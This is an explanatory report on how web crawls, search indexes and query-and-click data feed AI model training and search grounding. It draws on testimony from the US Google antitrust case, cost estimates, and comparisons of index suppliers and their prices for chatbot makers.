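# Web crawls, search indexes and click data as strategic assets in AI competition

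## What crawls, search indexes and click records are, and how AI systems use them

A web search engine depends on a crawl, which is a collection of pages that a program has gathered from across the web. It also depends on a search index, a database that organises those pages so that the engine can find the ones matching a query in a fraction of a second, and on click records, which show what people searched for and which results they clicked. AI companies want all three as well. They train language models on the text of web pages, look up current pages in an index when a user asks a question, and can use click records to judge which pages are worth reading.

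Search companies built up these assets long before chatbots existed. The largest holder is Google, which now also develops some of the leading AI models. In 2024, a US federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The assets may differ in how scarce they are, who holds them, and whether they give their holder a lasting lead in AI. Anyone with enough computers can fetch a public page again if the site allows it, but they can't go back and collect the clicks that people made on another company's search engine.

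### One page's path through a search engine

Suppose a bicycle repair shop in Paris adds a page to its website on how to fix a slipping chain. The web has no central registry, so a search engine has to discover the page using a crawler, a program that automatically fetches pages and follows their links to other pages. According to Google's guide for website owners, its crawler, Googlebot, gets addresses from earlier visits, from links on known pages (such as the shop's home page), and from sitemaps, which are lists of pages that site owners submit. An algorithm determines which sites Googlebot visits, how often, and how many pages it fetches from each. If the shop's server starts returning errors, Googlebot slows down to avoid overloading it.

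Before fetching the page, a compliant crawler looks for a file named robots.txt at the top level of the shop's site, where the owner sets out which pages each named crawler may fetch. Martijn Koster devised the method in 1994, and *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, later specified it as an internet standard. The file is divided into groups, each of which names one or more crawlers and lists the parts of the site they may or may not fetch. A crawler follows the group that carries its own name. If there is none, it follows the group marked with an asterisk, and if that is missing too, no rules apply. If two rules in a group match the same address, the crawler follows the longer, more specific one. The shop could therefore limit one company's crawler to a single folder and leave the whole site open to the rest.

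The standard also covers what happens when a crawler cannot get robots.txt. If the server responds that the file does not exist, the crawler may fetch anything. If the server is broken and gives no usable response, the crawler must treat the whole site as off limits, at least for the first few weeks.

Robots.txt cannot block a crawler. Koster and colleagues describe its rules as ones that crawlers "are requested to honor" and add that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". Following them is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. An owner who wants to keep a page private needs an access control such as a password. Listing the page in robots.txt can even reveal its address, because anyone can read the file.

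After Googlebot fetches the shop's page, Google renders it by running the page's code in a recent version of the Chrome browser to get what a visitor would see. Many sites load their text with scripts, so a crawler that skipped this step might store a nearly empty page. Google then analyses the page's words, title, images and image descriptions. It groups the page with any close copies elsewhere on the web and picks the most representative one to show. If a large cycling site had copied the shop's instructions, Google might show that site's page instead.

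The search engine adds the pages it keeps to an index, which in its simplest form lists the places where each word occurs, like the index at the back of a book. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which sets out the remedies in the Google case, describes how Google builds its index. Many pages never get in, because Google scores the pages it crawls and tries to leave out those without value to users, such as pages full of spam. For each page it keeps, Google stores an identifier, the web address, the dates when it first saw the page and last crawled it, a spam score, and a marker for the type of device. An index therefore contains many judgements about pages that a raw crawl lacks, and a rival with a copy of every page would still have to make them.

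When a cyclist searches for help with a slipping chain, many pages in the index may match, and ranking puts them in order. Google ranks pages using signals, which are measurements of a page or of how well it fits the query. Some signals are simple counts, such as how often people clicked on a page after a particular query. PageRank, an early Google invention, scores a page by the number and importance of the links that point to it. Other signals come from machine-learning models that find patterns in very large datasets. Google combines signals into further signals, and those into a final score. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia compared the result to a pyramid with a top-level signal as its capstone. Ranking also depends on the searcher's circumstances. For example, Google says a search for bicycle repair shops brings up different results in Paris and in Hong Kong.

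Query-and-click data, which the US court papers call user-side data, are records of what people searched for, what the search engine showed them and what they clicked. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia describes a Google system named Glue as a kind of "super query log". It holds the text and language of the query, the user's location and device, the results and other features on the page, and what the user did there, including which links they hovered over. A search engine can also record whether someone came back from a page and how quickly, and a quick return suggests the page didn't help. Navboost, a part of Glue that a trial witness described as "just a giant table", adds up the clicks on web results for each query.

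After enough visits, that table shows that people with slipping chains tend to choose the shop's page, which no one could learn from the page alone. The record then affects crawling and indexing. Signals of quality and popularity help determine how often Googlebot returns to a page, and the queries help Google see which pages its index should contain.

### Page text for pre-training

An AI company can draw on this chain near its beginning and take only the text. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, predicts the next token in a sequence. A token is a small unit of language, roughly one short word. The computer scientist Gregory Durrett, an expert witness for the government in the Google case, gave the court an example (Durrett, 2025, *Testimony of Prof. Gregory Durrett*). Given the unfinished sentence "A child plays on the", the model assigns a probability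 of 50% to "playground", 15% each to "swing" and "slide", and smaller shares to other words. A model produces whole passages by predicting one token after another.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building such a model. Developers start with a network whose parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its predictions, do not yet produce anything useful. They run enormous amounts of text through it, most of it from public web pages, and adjust the parameters so that the predictions reflect that text. The resulting base model is good at continuing a text but often poor at other tasks. In one of Durrett's examples, a base model given the question of when Abraham Lincoln was born continues with the same question about George Washington and then John Adams. This is a reasonable way to continue a quiz sheet, but it doesn't give the user the date.

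In post-training, developers train the base model further on narrower collections, such as users' questions paired with good answers, mathematics problems or computer code, until it performs the tasks they want. Post-training relies more on examples chosen for a purpose than pre-training does, which takes most of its material from the web.

The shop's page might enter pre-training as a few hundred tokens in a vast collection, or developers might filter it out first. They discard much of what a crawler brings back, using both fixed rules and machine-learned filters to remove duplicates, spam and junk. To illustrate why, Durrett showed the court a Reddit thread whose title is one long run of the letter m.

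Some AI companies gather pages with their own crawlers. An AI crawler is any crawler that collects pages to train a model, build an AI search index, or answer one user's request, and OpenAI runs a separate program for each of these jobs. GPTBot collects pages that may go into training, OAI-SearchBot serves ChatGPT's search features, and ChatGPT-User visits a page when a user's question calls for it. The bicycle shop can use robots.txt to admit OAI-SearchBot and refuse GPTBot. This tells OpenAI not to train on the shop's page, which can still appear in ChatGPT's search answers. If the shop admits both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes. Robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a person starts the visit. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Google pre-trains Gemini on text from a repository of pages visited by Googlebot, its search crawler.

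### The index for grounding

A model's training text ends at a date called its knowledge cutoff. Durrett asked the court to imagine a model trained in October 2024 and a user who wants to know who Kendrick Lamar's musical guest was at the 2025 Super Bowl halftime show. No page in the training data can contain the answer, since the show had not yet happened. The model may respond that it does not know, or it may produce a plausible but wrong name, which engineers call a hallucination. The court used a similar example in its opinion, Taylor Swift's engagement in 2025. The developer could retrain the model with newer pages, but this is expensive and takes weeks or months, and by then the new model will also lack the latest news.

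Grounding avoids the retraining by giving a model retrieved documents, often search results, on which to base its answer. The chatbot's software turns the user's question into a search query and sends it to a search engine, which looks in its index and returns the best-matching pages or extracts from them. The software then passes that text to the model with the question, and the model uses the text to write a reply, often with links to the pages. In Durrett's example, the grounded model correctly names SZA without any change to its parameters, because the new fact was in the text it received. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is strictly one technique for grounding, though many people use the two terms interchangeably.

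Models without search fail most clearly on recent events, but they can also fail on older facts that rarely appear in their training text. Durrett repeatedly asked the OpenAI models of early 2025 whom the British linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985. Without search, they gave various wrong answers, although the question is easy with a search that finds the right page. Better training can help with such questions, and newer models may well do better on them, but no training method can supply a fact that did not exist when the training text was collected, such as the answer to the Super Bowl question. The need for access to current pages therefore seems likely to outlast the need for help with obscure ones.

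The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that grounding AI answers in search results reduces hallucinations but does not eliminate them. It also found that AI products treat search results as fact, so poor results lead directly to poor answers. A chatbot does not necessarily need the best results a search engine can produce, however. Google grounds Gemini with a system called FastSearch, which retrieves fewer documents than ordinary Google Search and returns lower-quality results, but does so faster. Google evidently considers the extra speed worth the lower quality for its own models.

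### Query-and-click data for ranking and filtering

Click records affect a chatbot's answers mostly through ranking. A grounded model usually receives text from only a few pages, and the ranking determines which ones. If the shop's page on slipping chains ranks too low, its advice won't reach the answer, however good it is. Past clicks can help move the page up.

Search data can also be used to train models. Google used what a witness called "Search data" to post-train the model that writes its AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of some results pages. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that the plaintiffs never explained what kind of data this was or how much it mattered.

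Developers can also use search signals to choose text for pre-training. Durrett showed the court an internal Google email of June 2024 whose sender had just received approval to use several search signals in pre-training Gemini. The plan was to give more weight to "good, authoritative pages" and less to spammy or untrustworthy ones. Weighting a page means including its text more or less often than it occurs in the crawl. A search company can filter pages using scores it has already produced for search, whereas a developer without a search engine has to build a filter from scratch.

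It is harder to establish how much of this depends on users' clicks. Durrett argued that Google can filter its training text with user-side data. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted testimony that Google does not pre-train its base Gemini models on click-and-query data, having considered the idea and found the benefit not worth the cost. Both can be true, because a developer can keep click logs out of the training text and still select pages using a score partly based on clicks. But the court also found that Google's measures of page quality rest largely on sources other than user data, and the email shows only that permission was given and some experiments were planned, with no measured gain. The email is fairly strong evidence that Google saw a use for its search engine's page scores in training its language models, but much weaker evidence that the clicks themselves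 matter there.

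## Who owns the largest crawls and indexes, and what they cost to build

Only a few companies have a web index large enough to answer most searches on their own. Brave (2026), which makes a browser and a search engine, counts three such indexes in the West, namely Google's, Microsoft's Bing and its own. Brave sells access to its index, so it has an interest in counting few competitors. Yandex in Russia and Baidu in China also run their own indexes, and OpenAI has started one because it had trouble with the quality of other companies' results.

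In principle, a rival with enough money could gather most of this material again from the open web. The work required to turn a list of web addresses into a page of search results determines how much money it would need and whether money would be enough.

### The steps and where the costs fall

A crawler finds new addresses faster than it can fetch the pages behind them. Some lead to pages it already has under another address, and others lead to pages that a program generates endlessly, such as an online calendar where each month links to the next. Google crawls trillions of pages, according to testimony that the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted.

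A newcomer no longer has to find every web address itself. Common Crawl, a non-profit that gives away copies of part of the web, publishes the addresses of the pages in each release. Its *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 768 million addresses that no earlier release had visited. Obscure pages remain hard to find. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT at OpenAI, told the court that the company may not know that uncommon sources exist. A search engine can sometimes use links to list a page it has never fetched, but it must have fetched another page that contains such a link.

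A crawler also has to revisit pages, because they change. Pandu Nayak, the Google vice-president in charge of search quality, testified at trial in October 2023 that CNN's home page changes about every 15 minutes, a Wikipedia article changes more slowly, and a blog post he wrote in 2004 may never change. A search engine therefore estimates how often each page changes and schedules its visits accordingly. Visiting one page every 15 minutes takes 96 fetches a day, so a million pages like CNN's would need 96 million. Brave reports that it adds or refreshes more than 100 million pages a day in an index of 40 billion. At that rate, visiting every page equally often would leave more than a year between visits, so Brave has to visit many pages even less often to keep the busy ones current.

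A start-up can rent a thousand servers in an afternoon, but more servers do not fully solve this problem. Each visit also uses the website's computers, and a small site can answer only so many requests an hour. Nayak said Google uses subtle and careful algorithms to keep its index fresh without overwhelming the sites it crawls.

The search engine then discards much of what it has crawled. To find exact copies, software computes a short fingerprint from each page's text and looks for matches. A changed date or advertisement would alter the fingerprint, so to find near copies the software compares fingerprints of many short runs of words. These methods are old and cheap to run. Filtering spam takes more continuing effort because spammers change their methods when a filter starts to catch them.

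This filtering matters as much as the size of the index. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), a government lawyer suggests that a bigger index needs more investment, and Nayak replies that bigger is "not necessarily better, because you might fill it with junk". He adds that a company could fit more useful information into the same storage by removing junk.

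Search engines commonly sort the remaining pages into tiers. Pages that are likely to answer many searches go into fast memory, often with copies on many machines, and the rest go onto slower, cheaper storage. The engine searches the slower tiers when the fast one does not supply enough good matches. This saves a lot of money because most pages in a large index rarely come up in searches.

When someone searches for "slipping chain", Google looks up the index's list of pages for each word, known as a postings list, and keeps the pages that appear on both. A simple match can produce 10 million pages, too many to examine in the time available, so Google sorts the lists to put pages likely to be good early and stops when it has tens of thousands. It then uses various signals, including PageRank and past clicks, to reduce these to several hundred. Deep-learning models, which need far more computing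 per page, adjust the scores of that small group. One of them, RankEmbed, also retrieves some pages itself.

Nayak named machines, network bandwidth and storage as the main expenses of creating an index, and called the total a very significant cost. Answering each query adds to that cost. But some work that once took years of specialised engineering has become easier. Neeva, a subscription search engine co-founded by Google's former advertising chief, Sridhar Ramaswamy, planned in 2019 to use deep learning in place of traditional retrieval methods. Ramaswamy testified in *U.S.A. et al v. Google LLC* (2023) that this worked well for correcting misspellings, finding related queries and identifying the main topic of a long page. Much better language models are now available to anyone, so a new search company would probably find these tasks easier still. Running such models over billions of pages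 would still be expensive. The court quoted an internal Google document that described deep models as having unique capabilities "at high cost".

### What the owners have disclosed

The usual figure for Google's index, about 400 billion documents in 2020, comes from a question that Kenneth Dintzer, a lawyer for the government, put to Nayak. Asked whether the number was right, Nayak answered, "I don't know the specific number, but maybe." Earlier that day he had spoken of an index of hundreds of billions of documents, so his sworn testimony supports the order of magnitude but not the exact figure.

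The figure may also be out of date. Nayak agreed that the number of documents had fallen for a time, and he did not know whether the size of the index had changed in the three years before the trial. He said the number fell because the average page had grown, as had the notes Google stores about each page, so the same storage held fewer pages. He thought this had not harmed search quality overall. The number of pages is therefore a poor measure of how much a company has invested in its index.

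Gemini's pre-training text comes from a repository called Docjoins. Its main part holds public web pages that Googlebot visited at least once in the last few months, according to an internal Google document quoted in paragraph 29 of the 2025 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The public version of the opinion redacts the number of pages. The document describes Common Crawl as "much smaller, with only a bit over 3 B in the latest release". The court did not publish a ratio, and the 400 billion figure for the search index can't be used to calculate one, because a search index and a store of fetched pages are different collections.

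The comparison also covers only one Common Crawl release, although a developer can combine many. About 35% of the pages in the November 2026 release came from addresses that Common Crawl had never visited before, so several releases together cover much more of the web than one, though some of the copies will be old. Google's internal document still shows that the company regards its own store as far larger than the best-known free alternative, and Google had no obvious reason to exaggerate there.

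Microsoft's index is harder to size. Google has compared it with its own by taking a large sample of typical queries and checking how many of the pages Bing returned were in Google's index, then doing the same in reverse. Nayak testified that Google had most of the pages Bing returned, while Bing lacked a meaningful share of the pages Google returned. The gap was wider for long-tail queries, which are so rare that a search engine has few or no past clicks to learn from. The charts were confidential, so the public did not see the numbers.

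Google presented this comparison in its own defence, and the method can overstate the harm to users. Bing may lack the page Google would show but have another that answers the question equally well. The difference between common and rare queries is more informative than either result alone, because the same method produced both. A comprehensive index seems to matter most when someone searches for something that only a few pages contain.

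In a 2026 article promoting its search service, Brave claimed that its index had 40 billion pages. If the figure is right, that is about a tenth as many as Google's index may have had in 2020. OpenAI has described its index by the share of questions it should answer, and in 2025 Turley told the court that the goal was 80% of ChatGPT's search queries.

Mojeek, a small British search engine, also runs its own web crawl, as do newer companies such as Perplexity and Exa, which build search for AI products. Even recent page counts are hard to compare between companies, because a company might count every web address on its list, the pages it has fetched, or only the pages it can return to a user. These counts could differ widely for the same index, and the count of addresses would be by far the largest.

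| Owner | What the figure measures | Size | Date | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Documents in the search index | About 400 billion | 2020 | Put to a witness at trial, who answered "maybe" |
| Google | Pages in Docjoins | Blank in the public opinion | Before September 2025 | Internal Google document |
| Microsoft | Share of Google's results that Bing's index contained | Confidential | Before October 2023 | Google's own test, described in testimony |
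| Brave | Pages in the search index | 40 billion | 2026 | Company claim |
| OpenAI | Share of queries its own index should answer | 80% | 2025 | Testimony about a goal |
| Common Crawl | Pages in one release | 2.20 billion | November 2026 | Published files that anyone can count |

### A rough price for 400 billion pages

Common Crawl's figures allow an estimate of how much storage an index on Google's scale might need. The November 2026 release holds 2.20 billion pages in 382 tebibytes, or about 191 kilobytes a page. At that size, 400 billion pages would fill about 76 petabytes (76 million gigabytes). Common Crawl compresses the same release to 88 tebibytes, or 44 kilobytes a page, which would reduce the total for 400 billion pages to 17.5 petabytes. The extracted text, without the code that lays out each page, compresses to only about 3 kilobytes a page, so an AI company that wanted only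 text for pre-training could fit 400 billion pages into about 1.2 petabytes.

At two cents a gigabyte per month, roughly what large cloud companies have long charged for standard storage in bulk, the uncompressed pages would cost about $18 million a year to store, the compressed pages about $4 million, and the compressed text about $300,000. A company with its own data centres would probably pay less. A compressed index of 40 billion pages, the size Brave reports, would cost about $420,000 a year to store.

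The cost of fetching depends more on how the crawler treats each page. Cloud companies generally don't charge for incoming data, so the main expense is the servers. Suppose a server rented for 20 cents an hour can fetch 100 pages a second. One pass over 400 billion pages would take 1.1 million server-hours and cost about $220,000. But a crawler that renders each page in a browser, as Google's does, needs far more computing. If rendering took two seconds of processor time per page, at four cents per processor-hour, one pass would cost nearly $9 million, and monthly passes would cost more than $100 million a year.

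These server rates are assumed round numbers, and the bill would change in proportion to them. At other rates, keeping old copies is still likely to be cheap, while repeatedly fetching and rendering pages can cost many times more. A company can save most of that money by rendering only the pages that need it and revisiting the rest less often, but it must first learn which pages those are.

Speed is a separate constraint. Common Crawl gathered its 2.20 billion pages in two weeks, and at that rate 400 billion pages would take about seven years. To finish in 30 days, a crawler would have to fetch about 154,000 pages a second without annoying site operators.

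The estimate leaves out several large items. Google fetches trillions of pages and keeps hundreds of billions, so a newcomer that chose pages no better than Google does would pay to fetch many that it later discards. The estimate also omits storage for the postings lists and the notes about each page, and the many fast machines needed to answer queries from them. The page size is uncertain too, because Common Crawl cuts off any file at 5 mebibytes and its selection of pages may differ from Google's. The calculation also applies a 2026 page size to a 2020 document count, although Nayak testified that pages have grown over time.

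Engineers could easily cost more than storage. Ramaswamy thought Neeva needed 100 to 150 of them to run a search service for the United States and western Europe. At $300,000 a year each, including overheads, they would cost $30 million to $45 million a year. That is a lot for a start-up, but a company that trains frontier AI models could afford both the engineers and the storage.

### Whether a newcomer can build a competitive index

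The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia nevertheless found that the size of Google's index gives it a key advantage over small search engines and AI companies. It based this partly on what the industry calls the 80–20 problem. With a lot of capital, a company can build an index in the short to medium term that answers 80% of queries. The other 20% are long-tail queries, whose answers may be on a few obscure pages the company has never found.

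Gabriel Weinberg, who runs the search engine DuckDuckGo, testified that a company can reach 80% quickly and that access to Google's index would be very useful for the rest. Turley expected such access to speed up OpenAI's work on its own index. Both men's companies stood to benefit from an order to share the data, so their testimony calls for some caution. The judge asked Eddy Cue, a senior Apple executive, what a competitor would need to challenge Google for the default position in Apple's Safari browser. Cue answered that AI products already had good language models and needed only a larger search index.

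Neeva's history suggests that a small team can build an index that answers most queries. The company at first showed results from Bing, then began building its own crawler and index in late 2019. Ramaswamy testified that by 2022 its own systems answered "60-odd percent" of queries, and that the company felt very confident of reaching 80% or 90%. Neeva had about 50 people at the time. He believed that its results for technical queries, such as programmers' error messages, were better than Bing's and very comparable to Google's. He also agreed that Neeva had built an index for the United States that would allow it to compete with Google.

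Ramaswamy was a government witness, but he made these statements under questioning by Google's lawyer and they helped Google, so they deserve more weight than a company's advertising. However, he was describing his own start-up. Neeva still sent more than a third of its queries elsewhere in 2022, and his confidence about the rest was a forecast. Software questions may also be an unusually easy area to compete in, because so much material about programming is online.

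Neeva licensed anonymous data to help train its first models. Ramaswamy put the cost at several million dollars a year, probably under $5 million. He called these datasets small and said that Google and Bing could have bought them too. Neeva also collected its own quality ratings from paid raters.

Neeva closed its search engine in June 2023, less than two years after launch. Search Engine Land's *Neeva is shutting down its ads-free search engine* reported that the founders blamed a shortage of users, the rise of generative AI and the state of the economy. In their closing announcement, quoted in TechHQ's *AI in search*, they distinguished building a search engine from persuading people to switch to it. They described the steps needed to change a default search setting as unnecessary friction. Neeva had also asked Apple to list it among the search engines in Safari, but the discussions produced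 no agreement.

Ramaswamy estimated that Neeva could support itself on $200 million to $300 million a year. At about $50 per subscriber, it would have needed four to six million paying customers. *Google's former ad boss Sridhar Ramaswamy is pivoting from consumer search* (Guzman, 2023) adds that Microsoft was by then planning to spend billions on a similar AI search product. The data company Snowflake bought Neeva for $185 million, according to Google's lawyer. The founders did not cite the quality of the index as a reason for closing, but Neeva lacked the users and money to continue long enough to find out how hard the last 20% would have been.

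Brave has lasted longer. By its own account, it relied on third parties for about 13% of queries when it launched its search engine in 2021. It later removed Bing and now answers from its own index by default. In 2026 it reported tens of millions of queries a day and said that its search service supplied most of the ten leading language models. This is better evidence that a company outside the technology giants can maintain an index and that customers will pay for it. It is less clear how well Brave answers long-tail queries compared with Google, because Brave's main evidence of quality is its own comparisons.

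Brave also had its own browser, an advantage most start-ups lack. Brave Search is the default for most new users of the browser, whereas Neeva had to persuade each user to change a setting. Users can also choose to send Brave anonymous data about the pages they visit, which it uses to build its index. This helps Brave find pages that people read, including some that a crawler might take a long time to reach.

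Large search engines may also get permission to crawl more easily. Crawlers cost website owners money, and owners hope for visitors in return. Mikhail Parakhin of Microsoft testified that owners therefore give bigger search engines more latitude and often prohibit small ones from crawling, according to the summary in *Here's Why Scale Is Vital for Search Engines*. Microsoft competes with Google and stood to benefit from this argument, but the incentive he described is plausible. If he is right, a new search engine would need users before it could crawl some of the pages that would help attract them.

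The evidence suggests that a well-funded company with good engineers can reproduce the commonly used part of a web index within a few years. It also supports the court's view that Google has a real lead on rare queries. How much that lead matters to an AI company depends on what its users ask. A chatbot that explains well-known subjects needs far fewer pages than one that has to find a discontinued bicycle part or a small town's parking rules.

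### Pages that no crawler reaches

Even Google's crawler misses a great deal of what people write online. It has no account, so it cannot read private messages, closed groups, company documents or most other pages that require a password. It also misses some public information, such as the price of a flight on a certain day, because the database holding it returns an answer only after a visitor fills in a form.

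Search companies get some of this material by agreement. Google receives feeds from X, Instagram and TikTok by arrangement, and it gets sports scores, flight data and hotel inventory in real time. The government asked for an order requiring Google to share its index, including databases built from such feeds and partnerships. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia limited the order to material crawled from the web. It saw no evidence that rivals were unable to get the other data on ordinary commercial terms.

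The court pointed out that Microsoft had entered hundreds of partnerships for structured data by 2020, that OpenAI had made deals with some publishers, and that Yahoo had agreements with Tripadvisor, Yelp and Skyscanner. These examples show that such data is for sale. They are weaker evidence that a small company could buy a feed from Instagram, because its owner, Meta, develops its own AI models and could refuse.

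Much of what people in China read and publish is inside WeChat, Tencent's messaging app. Besides private chats, it carries articles from companies and public bodies, and small programs that work like websites. Tencent can search this material for its own products. An outside crawler will find little of it, so a search engine or chatbot maker that wants the rest needs Tencent's consent.

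## Whether chatbot makers build, rent or scrape a search index

A chatbot maker needs a search index to answer from current pages. It can build one, pay another company for search results, or buy Google's results from a scraper, a firm that runs automated searches on Google and sells the results. The choice depends partly on how good search results must be for a chatbot to use them.

### From a question to a cited answer

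A chatbot can search the web by having its model write a query, which its software sends to a search service. Suppose a cyclist in Paris tells a chatbot that her chain keeps slipping, that her usual shop is shut on Mondays, and that she needs someone to look at it today. A search engine would handle that message badly, so the model might write "bicycle repair 11th arrondissement open Monday" instead. Michael Schechter, Microsoft's vice-president of growth for Bing, told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that the company's chatbot works this way and then reads Bing's results much as a person would.

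The service returns a ranked list of pages, usually with an extract from each. Eddy Cue of Apple described a model reading the first 10 links and gathering the information in them. Perplexity, whose chatbot is built around search, takes extracts from the pages, reranks them itself and has a language model combine them. The chatbot then adds citations, which in the Gemini app are links to addresses the search returned, according to testimony in a US Department of Justice exhibit. If the first results don't answer the question, many chatbots now search again with a new query.

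An early mistake in this chain is hard to repair. Schechter gave the example of someone asking Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, about nearby pizza restaurants. If Bing got few local queries because its local results were poor, he said, Copilot might have had too few examples to learn to write good ones. The answer would also depend on Bing's data. If a search returns ten pages about the wrong neighbourhood, the model can at best detect the problem and search again.

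### What FastSearch suggests about the index a chatbot needs

Google's engineers had to decide how much search quality Gemini needs, and they chose to ground it with FastSearch, a faster but lower-quality retrieval system. FastSearch relies mainly on signals from one ranking model, RankEmbed, and returns a short ranked list. Google also uses it for AI Overviews, as Durrett showed the court.

A model might manage with weaker search ranking than a person, because it can read all ten results in a moment and ignore the bad ones, while a person looks at the first few links and may give up if they are poor. Search speed matters more for a model, because the user still has to wait for it to write an answer after the search ends.

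One commentator quoted by Search Engine Journal suspected that FastSearch skips many of Google's spam and quality signals, which would explain why spammy sites turned up in early AI Overviews. He was guessing from outside the company, but his guess fits the testimony that FastSearch returns lower-quality results.

Elizabeth Reid, who runs Google Search, agreed in testimony that the Gemini app draws on Google's web index through FastSearch and relies on a subset of Google's ranking. The app also gets parts of the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things. Google has shown that a chatbot can do without some of the ranking, but Gemini still uses a very large index. Google has not tried to run it on an index the size of Brave's, so we can infer little from FastSearch about how many pages a rival needs.

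### How much search improves accuracy

The question about Bernard Comrie's marriage comes from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one correct answer each, which OpenAI published in 2024. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, answered 38.2% correctly without search, a figure that Durrett showed the court in 2025. The figure is now dated, because several generations of models have replaced GPT-4o.

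In March 2025 OpenAI reported that versions of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini with web search scored 90% and 88% on the same test. The small model with search did far better than a large one without it. OpenAI had trained both versions specially to use search, so the pages they retrieved don't account for the whole gain. The test also favors search, because each answer had to have a supporting web page, and some questions people ask a chatbot have no such page.

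Changing the quality of the search service while keeping the same model is a better test of what a company gets for its money. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) did this with difficult questions that need several searches. Models searched a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents using different retrieval methods. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with an old method that matches words. With a newer one that compares the meaning of query and document, it answered 70.1% correctly and needed fewer searches.

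That is a large difference for a model that could search without limit, and it is evidence against the idea that a clever enough model can make up for poor retrieval. But the questions were much harder than most of what people ask chatbots, and Google may well be right that FastSearch is good enough for ordinary questions. The experiment also doesn't measure the value of a bigger index, since every method searched the same documents.

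### Who supplies each chatbot

Chatbot makers rarely disclose where their search results come from. Much of what is publicly known comes from the 2025 remedies hearing in the Google case, and some of the arrangements described there may have changed since.

Google, which makes Gemini, and Microsoft, which makes Copilot, each own a search index. Microsoft uses Bing to ground some Copilot queries. Schechter, a Bing executive, said that Copilot is "only as good as the data that Bing has".

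Anthropic and Meta have both rented access to a search index. When Anthropic added web search to Claude in March 2025, its published list of subcontractors included Brave, which says it supplies most of the leading models. Meta rented from Google, a direct competitor. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google had agreed to provide Meta with a search interface for grounding Meta's models.

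Perplexity runs its own crawler and index. In September 2025 it began selling access to that index, which it said covered hundreds of billions of pages. It has also bought Google results from SerpApi, a scraping company, if the customer list in Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) is right.

Apple depends on other companies' models as well as their search results. In December 2024 it began building ChatGPT into its devices under a deal that includes revenue-share payments, and in January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Gemini models would underlie a new version of Siri. A deal for models does not determine which search index Siri uses. Google would be an obvious supplier because Apple has a long-standing deal to make it the default search engine in Safari, but that is only an inference.

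### OpenAI's refused request and its own index

After its trouble with other search providers, OpenAI asked Google for a partnership in July 2024. Google declined the next month and said the deal would involve too many competitors, according to correspondence shown at the hearing and reported by Reuters.

Meta competes with Google in chatbots too, so Google evidently had no fixed rule against supplying rivals. The court did not explain the difference. Google may have refused OpenAI because ChatGPT was by then the most popular chatbot and the most likely to draw people away from Google Search. The main weakness of renting an index is that the owner of the best one may refuse to supply it, as Google did here. The 2025 judgment requires Google to supply search results to approved rivals, within limits.

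OpenAI wanted its own index to answer 80% of queries, but Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified in April 2025 that "we haven't even gotten to the 80 percent yet". He said a high-quality index would take several years to build.

Turley also believed, though he gave no measurement, that a bit more than half of what people want to do in ChatGPT relies on long-tail queries. In the 80–20 problem, the long tail makes up only the hardest 20%. The two figures may not conflict, because a rare query can have its answer on a well-known page, and an index of popular pages would still cover many such queries. But people write longer and more specific sentences to chatbots than they type into a search box, and if Turley is even roughly right, gaps in a small index affect a chatbot more often than a search engine.

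OpenAI seems to have filled some of the gap with Google's results anyway. The Information reported in August 2025 that the company had used data from SerpApi to help ChatGPT answer questions about current events.

### What a renter can buy

Google sells grounding through Vertex AI, its cloud service for developers. Customers receive information from FastSearch's results but not the ranked list itself, which Reid testified that Google withholds to protect its intellectual property. According to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI APIs for building search and RAG experiences*, Gemini runs the search and writes the answer from what it finds. This suits a shop or bank that wants a well-informed assistant but is of little use to a company that wants to ground its own model, which is why Meta's separate interface was worth having. Outside customers also do not receive the Knowledge Graph material that the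 Gemini app does.

Google has since moved these services into a larger product and renamed Vertex AI Search as Agent Search, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Search on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. The same platform accepts outside search suppliers. Parallel, a start-up that builds web search for AI systems, explains in *Google Gemini Enterprise* how developers can ground Gemini in its search results. Customers can therefore use Google's model without its index, but it is much harder to use the index without the model.

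Microsoft used to be the more open seller. For years its Bing search interface gave any paying developer a ranked list of results, and many small search engines and AI start-ups depended on it. Microsoft closed the interface to most of them on 11 August 2025, offering Grounding with Bing Search as a replacement. This service passes results to a model on Microsoft's cloud and gives the developer the model's answer with links. WIRED reported at the time that some large customers, such as DuckDuckGo, would keep direct access.

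The two biggest index owners in the West thus came to sell most developers answers instead of lists of results. A developer who buys answers has to use the seller's model and can't re-rank the results, combine them with another supplier's, or feed them to a model of its choice, as it could with a list.

Independent suppliers partly fill the gap Microsoft left. Brave sells ranked results and page extracts from its own index. Exa designed its index for software from the start, and it matches pages to a query by meaning more than by shared words. It can also return the full text of a page, so the customer doesn't have to fetch it.

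| Service | What the buyer receives | List price per 1,000 searches | Date of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing search interface (closed) | Ranked results | Up to $25 | Before August 2025 |
| Grounding with Bing Search | A model's answer with links | $35 | 2025 |
| Grounding with Google Search | Gemini's answer with links | $35, later $14 with Gemini 3 models | 2025 and early 2026 |
| Brave | Ranked results and extracts | $5 to $9 | 2025 |
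| Exa | Ranked results, with page text at extra cost | $5 | 2025 |
| Perplexity | Ranked results and extracts | $5 | 2025 |
| SerpApi | Google's results page as structured data | About $15 | 2025 |

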